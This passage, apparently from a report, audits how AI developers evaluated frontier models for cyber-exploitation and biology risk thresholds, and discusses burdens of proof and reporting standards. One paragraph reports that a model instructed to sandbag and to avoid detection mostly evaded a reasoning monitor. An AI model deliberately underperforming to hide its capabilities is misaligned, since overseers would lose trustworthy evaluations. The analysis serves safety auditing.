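| Novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Irregular's long scenarios | Whether the strategies were novel, and how well defended the targets were |

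The disagreement about "hardened" is the most important entry. OpenAI describes both of its targets as hardened, but Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may be using different standards for "hardened". Irregular also ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI's tests allowed web searches and a lot of compute. If the seven challenges are equally difficult, zero successes in seven attempts is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%.

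OpenAI's working attack on the official release shows that Astra can do this at least once, but Irregular's failures are stronger evidence on whether it meets the "many" requirement. OpenAI describes two successes from "several" expert-led evaluations but doesn't say how many systems Astra attempted, so an auditor can't calculate a success rate to help judge that requirement.

The human intervention was slight. The experts told Astra that it had attacked the wrong build, which is less help than telling it where to look, and Astra did the adaptation itself. Still, an operator without expertise might not have noticed that it was the wrong build. In a stricter test, the experts would say at the start that only the official release counts, then give no feedback until the end.

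Since either condition is enough, OpenAI didn't need to prove the second. Its evidence on the first is strong, and its verdict is reasonable if a browser, an operating system and the successes in Irregular's tests count as "many". Its evidence on the second, the attack condition, is weaker. On Irregular's short exercises, Astra averaged 100% in exploitation but only 52% in evasion. AISI's later tests on the Zero Energy range addressed part of this gap, but they didn't include defenders who respond.

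None of the evidence covers everything an attacker would do. Lee and Brumley exclude two steps from ExploitBench: turning an exploit into something an attacker can deploy, and making it work when the target's exact version is uncertain. The exploit condition arguably doesn't depend on either step, since it requires functional exploits, not successful campaigns. A system can meet a capability threshold well before it could carry out the harm that motivated the threshold.

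### Three burdens of proof

Saying that a threshold "cannot be ruled out" takes much less evidence than saying that a system has or has not reached it. Suppose a developer says that a system has reached a threshold when the probability is above 95%, that it has not when the probability is below 5%, and that it cannot rule the threshold out whenever the probability is above 5%. If the developer initially puts the probability at 30%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 44 to justify "has reached" and divide them by 8 to justify "has not reached". "Cannot rule out" requires no further evidence, because 30% is already above 5%.

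This rule explains why OpenAI could act on Astra after a few days of testing but needed more than three weeks for a firmer conclusion. It also explains why the flawed cut-off in Anthropic's trial did little damage, since safeguards stay on when a test is weak. If the developer had to prove danger before acting, a weak test would leave the safeguards off, and the developer would have little reason to improve the test.

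The rule has two drawbacks. It depends heavily on the starting belief, so a developer who starts at 4% can avoid safeguards with the same weak test. The rule can also become permanent. Once a system saturates the available tests, no result can divide the odds by 8, and the developer will be unable to rule the threshold out for any later system. That is acceptable when safeguards impose little burden. When they keep useful tools from security researchers or biologists, the developer should have to say what evidence would change its mind.

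"Has not reached" is the hardest verdict to defend for a capable system. OpenAI also gives this verdict in Astra's system card, where it concludes that Astra was below its Critical threshold for biology. It used four tasks that required predicting unpublished or held-out laboratory results, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on every task. On the protein task, it scored 0.40 against an indicative threshold of 0.60, which OpenAI had set partly by surveying 14 outside experts. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and difficult to set.

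The low scores on prediction are useful evidence that Astra lacks this one capability, but the threshold includes helping an expert, who may already have the capability or a specialised program that supplies it. OpenAI's list of bottlenecks also includes creative ideation, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and automation, and the prediction scores don't establish whether Astra can provide those.

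Deliberate underperformance is harder to exclude. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on the WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperformed on the biology tasks. But the result weakens any argument that a falsely low score would have looked suspicious. The cyber verdict is not affected, because a system can't produce a working exploit by trying to appear weak.

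### The details an auditor needs

*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in system cards. Under it, developers should explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the system's performance, what the system and the human baseline scored, and how the results affected the decision. The standard doesn't cover cyber tests, but the same questions apply to them. The table shows which missing details most limited each audit.

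| STREAM topic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the threat | How better plans translate into real uplift | How expert ratings relate to replacing a specialist | How many systems count as "many" |
| Construction and scoring | The range of scores in the acquisition trial | How experts decided that advice fell short | The exact configurations of the hardened targets |
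| Elicitation | Whether participants got the best help the system could give | How the RNA score changes with more tokens | How results change with Irregular's computing budget |
| Performance and baselines | The rubric behind the 25% baseline | How a human specialist would have scored with the panel | The number of expert-led attempts that failed |
| Effect on the decision | The origin of the fivefold cut-off | A result that would have changed the verdict | The weight given to Irregular's failures on fully hardened targets |

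Some of these details are hazardous to publish. OpenAI withholds product names and configurations because the flaws may still be unfixed, and a full acquisition rubric could give an attacker a checklist. But a developer can publish the maximum score on a rubric, the number of experts on a panel or the number of failed attempts without helping anyone build a weapon or an exploit. Ho and Berg make the same distinction and doubt that concern about hazardous information accounts for everything developers leave out.
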